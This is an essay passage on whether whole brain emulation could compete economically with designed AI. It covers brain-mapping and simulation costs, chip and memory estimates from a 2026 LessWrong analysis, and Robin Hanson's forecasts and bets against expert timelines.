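Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first wiring diagram of a worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace. In one mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

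Recording a living brain is harder to scale up than mapping a dead one. A laboratory can take years to image preserved tissue, but a live mouse has to survive the experiment, and its skull and tissue obstruct the recording. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its activity, then applying those rules to larger brains. A human emulation made this way would depend heavily on the rules, because nobody could have recorded most of the person's neurons.

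Simulations are also getting larger. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from databases about many mice, so it isn't a copy of any one animal. A 2024 simulation had as many neurons as a human brain, though the neurons were simplified. It needed 14,000 graphics chips and ran about 120 times slower than a brain, so simulating an hour of brain activity would have taken five days. These projects show that computers can handle that many neurons, but an emulation also needs the right connections between them.

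### What a simulation that cannot learn leaves out

Most of these models calculate how signals pass between neurons over milliseconds, but their connections are fixed, so past activity has no lasting effect on how they respond. In a living brain, connections strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days.

An emulated ward manager with fixed neural connections might answer a nurse's question sensibly, but it could not remember a family from one meeting to the next or learn which doctor never answers messages. A language model that keeps notes would fit the ward better.

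A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong treats learning as the most uncertain part of emulation. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* identifies the author by the username djbinder. In a note to readers, djbinder says that the ideas are the author's own and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped with the writing. Claude wrote most of the appendices, which the author edited less and which contain much of the detailed arithmetic on cost, so the results are best treated as rough.

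High-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so researchers can see a connection at only one moment. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine different ones at different times. Djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough, because nobody has worked out all the rules for how even one type of neuron changes.

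Small errors in those rules could matter a great deal for behavioural fit. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking can survive damage. But antidepressants, lost sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel. Djbinder expects an emulation with slightly wrong rules to resemble a person on long-term medication, recognisable but with a changed temperament. Eth's point that brains tolerate small errors may therefore hold over an afternoon's work but not over a year. An employer who wanted a manager with twenty years of good judgement would have to test the emulation for a long time before trusting it.

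### The cost of an hour's work

Djbinder's estimate of running costs starts from one of the more detailed neuron models that Zanichelli and colleagues considered. It divides each neuron into five parts and updates everything 10,000 times a second. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each needs about 80,000 calculations a second. The synapses alone therefore require

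170 × 10¹² × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

The neurons add only about 2 per cent. An H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, can do about 67 trillion calculations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic would take about 209,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory would raise the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million.

Much of that work is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a program could wait to update each synapse until a signal reaches it. Djbinder estimates that this would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and that using less precise numbers would double the speed again. Memory then becomes the main limit, because the computer must store the state of every synapse, including inactive ones. The central estimate is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000.

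At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 per hour of work. Djbinder thinks it might run up to five times as fast on current hardware, which would bring the cost down to as little as $8,000. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour in the analysis, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

Even the $8,000 figure holds only if the emulation works every hour it runs. If it needed to sleep and rest as a person does, and worked eight hours out of every 24, the cost would triple. Employers could avoid this by repeatedly starting new copies of a rested worker, as Hanson imagines, but each copy would lack what the previous one learned.

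The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. Each copy would cost $16–32 an hour. Even if the emulation worked five times as fast as a human, its owner would give up 250 to 500 AI copies for each human-speed worker gained. If future models need 100 chips each, that number falls to 40 copies.

A comparison by task looks worse for emulations. At the model prices djbinder uses, the text of a 2,000-word memo costs a few cents, while an emulation would spend several hours on it at thousands of dollars an hour. The few cents cover only the words of the finished memo. If the model produced 100 times as much text while reasoning and checking, it would cost several dollars, and the emulation would still cost thousands of times more.

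There would also be very few emulations. The analysis uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, which could run 2,000 emulations if all of them were used for it. Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a person. djbinder thinks even ten times faster is unlikely with this hardware, because at that speed calculating the neurons' activity alone would take slightly longer than the time available for each step of the simulation.

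### The assumptions that matter most

Using a simpler neuron model would save little unless it also needed less information about each synapse. A model that treats each neuron as a single point needs roughly a hundredth of the calculation, but once the program skips inactive synapses, djbinder's version needs only about 5,000 chips for arithmetic and uses the rest for their memory. If emulation turned out to need many more chemical details per synapse, the cost could rise well above the published range.

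Memory therefore deserves more attention than speed. Storing the synapses would take about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would require about 44,000 chips and cost nearly $90,000 an hour. The central estimate of 20,000 chips is lower because it assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has tested this on a realistic brain simulation. Deleting them might do no harm, or it might remove some of the habits and associations that made the person worth copying.

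Newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so about 7,000 of them could hold the 2 petabytes left after deletion. They also cost more to rent, so the total cost would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of chips. A computer designed for emulation, with a lot of memory and modest processing power, might cost much less than the $8,000 to $40,000 estimated for rented AI chips, which were built for a different purpose.

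Compression, which here means training an ordinary neural network to behave like the emulation, could change the result most. In 2020 the researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's abilities might take about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. djbinder's streamlined simulation needs several hundred times as many. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ per second when running an ordinary neural network, so if engineers could train such a network, it might need only one chip or a few and cost a few dollars an hour.

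To train the network, they would run the full emulation and record its behaviour. A year of its experience would cost between $70 million and $350 million (8,760 hours at $8,000 or $40,000 an hour), which is affordable for a product with millions of users. It would be harder to know whether the compressed version matches the original. Djbinder thinks it might capture the next few seconds of behaviour fairly easily, but is much less confident that it would capture how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years.

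This complicates Hanson's argument, because compression is the quickest way to make emulations cheap, but it could weaken the fit they are supposed to inherit from human brains. Like the digital twins, the compressed network would have been trained to imitate a person, though from far richer data. If it reproduced the person's behaviour but not the workings of their brain, Sandberg and Bostrom would call it a simulation rather than an emulation.

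### How far costs would have to fall

Fit with an economy built around human minds can decide between emulations and newly designed AI only when the difference in their running costs is about as small as the cost of adapting to that economy. The table compares djbinder's range with three possible targets, the last two taken from the earlier hospital example.

| Target | Cost per hour | Fall needed from $8,000 | Fall needed from $40,000 |
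|---|---|---|---|
| Senior knowledge worker | $200 | 40 times | 200 times |
| Human ward manager | $40 | 200 times | 1,000 times |
| Designed AI, including fitting | $11 | About 730 times | About 3,600 times |

If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, roughly the recent trend for graphics chips, emulations would reach $11 an hour in 24 to 30 years. That may be optimistic, since memory has tended to get cheaper more slowly than calculation. The cost that emulations have to match would probably fall too. If better methods cut the full cost of designed AI to $2 an hour, emulations would have to become 4,000 to 20,000 times cheaper.

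Making an emulation also requires a brain scan, which Djbinder estimates would cost about $100 billion at present using electron microscopy. A cheaper method swells the tissue with a gel so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its fine structure. If engineers could combine the best version of that method with much faster microscopes, a scan might cost about $4 billion. Spread over a billion hours of work, that would add $4 to each hour. The addition is trivial compared with a running cost of $8,000 an hour, but it would matter a great deal once running costs fell to a few dollars.

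The cost of scanning also limits which people anyone would copy. No hospital would pay $4 billion to scan its own ward manager. It would instead hire a copy of someone a large company had scanned. That copy would have general human abilities and perhaps a nurse's training, but no knowledge of the ward. Emulations would therefore have much less local knowledge than the phrase "a copy of your best worker" suggests.

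### Hanson's forecasts

Forecasts are a weaker kind of evidence than measurements of chips and brains, and many of the best-known ones about emulation answer different questions.

In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson said that reaching human intelligence by accumulating better software might take centuries. His estimate of two to four centuries for ordinary AI assumed that progress would continue at its past rate, one subfield at a time. A year after *The Age of Em* appeared, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The same basic approach then improved translation, programming and conversation together.

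Hanson underestimated language models in another forecast. He bet that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and the company's revenue in 2024 alone was several times that. These errors give good reason to discount his view of which technology will come first. They have less bearing on his argument about fit, which could be right even if he badly misjudged the pace of AI.

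In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his analysis would usefully inform the future, or at least 30 per cent if his main assumptions held. He later raised the 5 per cent to 80 and offered to bet at even odds. He changed his estimate because of his arguments about why brain software would remain competitive, not because of any advance in scanning.

Hanson's 80 per cent concerns a period after ems have become as cheap as the median human worker. He predicted that em work would at some point in that period earn more than a certain share of world income, and that his book would then be a useful guide. He left the share and the length of the period open, though he thought 10 per cent of world income would be enough to make the scenario relevant. He did not say when this would happen, and designed AI could come first without proving him wrong.

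By 2026 Hanson had come to fear that the future in his book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped", as he said in Info-Tech Research Group's interview *Robin Hanson*. He still saw a substantial chance that emulations would be the first human-level AI. He also said the scenario had at least a 1 per cent chance, but he was explaining why it deserved a book, not giving his best guess.

### Polls and bets

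Hanson ran his two Twitter polls on 24 and 25 August 2017. In the first, he asked followers to assume a distant future full of software and say which current kind most of it would resemble. In the second, he asked them to assume that all such software was like either the software in brains or the software people write now, and say which would win where. The second poll thus ruled out new kinds of software, which helps to explain why only a quarter of respondents expected brain-like software to lose badly. Neither poll covered dates or costs. The respondents had chosen to follow Hanson, and they answered years before most of them could have used a capable language model.

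Hanson has bet Matthew Barnett, a former employee of Epoch AI, that ems will come before "de novo" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broadly capable designed AI. Barnett posted the question *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* on the forecasting site Metaculus. In autumn 2024, the combined forecast of 71 users was a 3 per cent chance that Hanson would win. These users were volunteers with an interest in forecasting, not a sample of neuroscientists, and AI has advanced a long way since then.

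Hanson and Joshua Fox made a separate bet that is closer to the economic contest. It is to be settled when artificial minds of human level or better first directly control more computing power than ordinary humans do. Hanson wins if minds closely based on or derived from brain emulations control most of the artificial minds' share at that point. Fox would then owe him the value of $3,000 invested in an American share index fund on the day of the bet.

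The two bets could have different winners. If designed AI reached human level first but emulations overtook it before artificial minds controlled more computing than people did, Hanson would lose to Barnett and beat Fox. He could also beat Fox if the emulations were heavily altered, since the terms include minds derived from them. But he could win either bet even if emulations' fit with an economy built around human minds made no difference, for example if they turned out to be more capable.

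### When experts expect emulation

Published dates for human emulation range over nearly a century, partly because people mean different things by success.

| Forecast | Who made it | Date for a human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 roadmap | Sandberg and Bostrom | Before 2050, if modelling neurons' electrical behaviour is enough |
| Later estimate | Sandberg | 2064 (median) |
| 2025 estimate | Max Schons | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |
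| 2025 survey | 312 neuroscientists | Around 2125 (median) |

World Finance's *The race to build a mind* quotes the roadmap's forecast, which assumes that a fairly simple model of the neuron is good enough. In *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, Sandberg gives even odds that the technology will exist by 2064. Zanichelli's co-author Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion in the 2030s and the first human one tens of billions. He gives both estimates very wide margins, and both depend on somebody first succeeding with a much smaller brain.

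*What Are Memories Made Of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed the broadest group, neuroscientists who included specialists in memory. Their median forecasts for emulation were around 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They also gave a median chance of about 40 per cent that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to make an emulation. Neuroscientists may be too cautious about work outside their own speciality, but they know the practical difficulties better than most forecasters do. Schons and Sandberg have spent years on emulation, so they have more relevant knowledge and perhaps more reason for hope.

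More funding could bring these dates forward. World Finance notes that the European Union gave Henry Markram's ten-year project to model the human brain roughly €1 billion, while Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in a single AI company. Advanced AI could also do much of the research. Djbinder thinks that even then, an emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year, because neurons need time to mature in dishes and the method would need testing on mice before anyone scanned a person.

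A longer gap would tend to make emulations cheaper but reduce the advantage they get from fitting workplaces built for human minds. If emulations followed highly capable AI by only a year or two, most workplaces would still suit human minds, but an hour of emulated work might still cost thousands of dollars. If they arrived in 2064 or 2125, computing might be cheap enough for fit to matter, but designed AI would have had decades to learn the old arrangements and replace them. Emulations would do best if they arrived soon and somebody found a way to run them at a small fraction of today's estimated cost, but AI good enough to find that way would probably also be good at fitting into existing workplaces.
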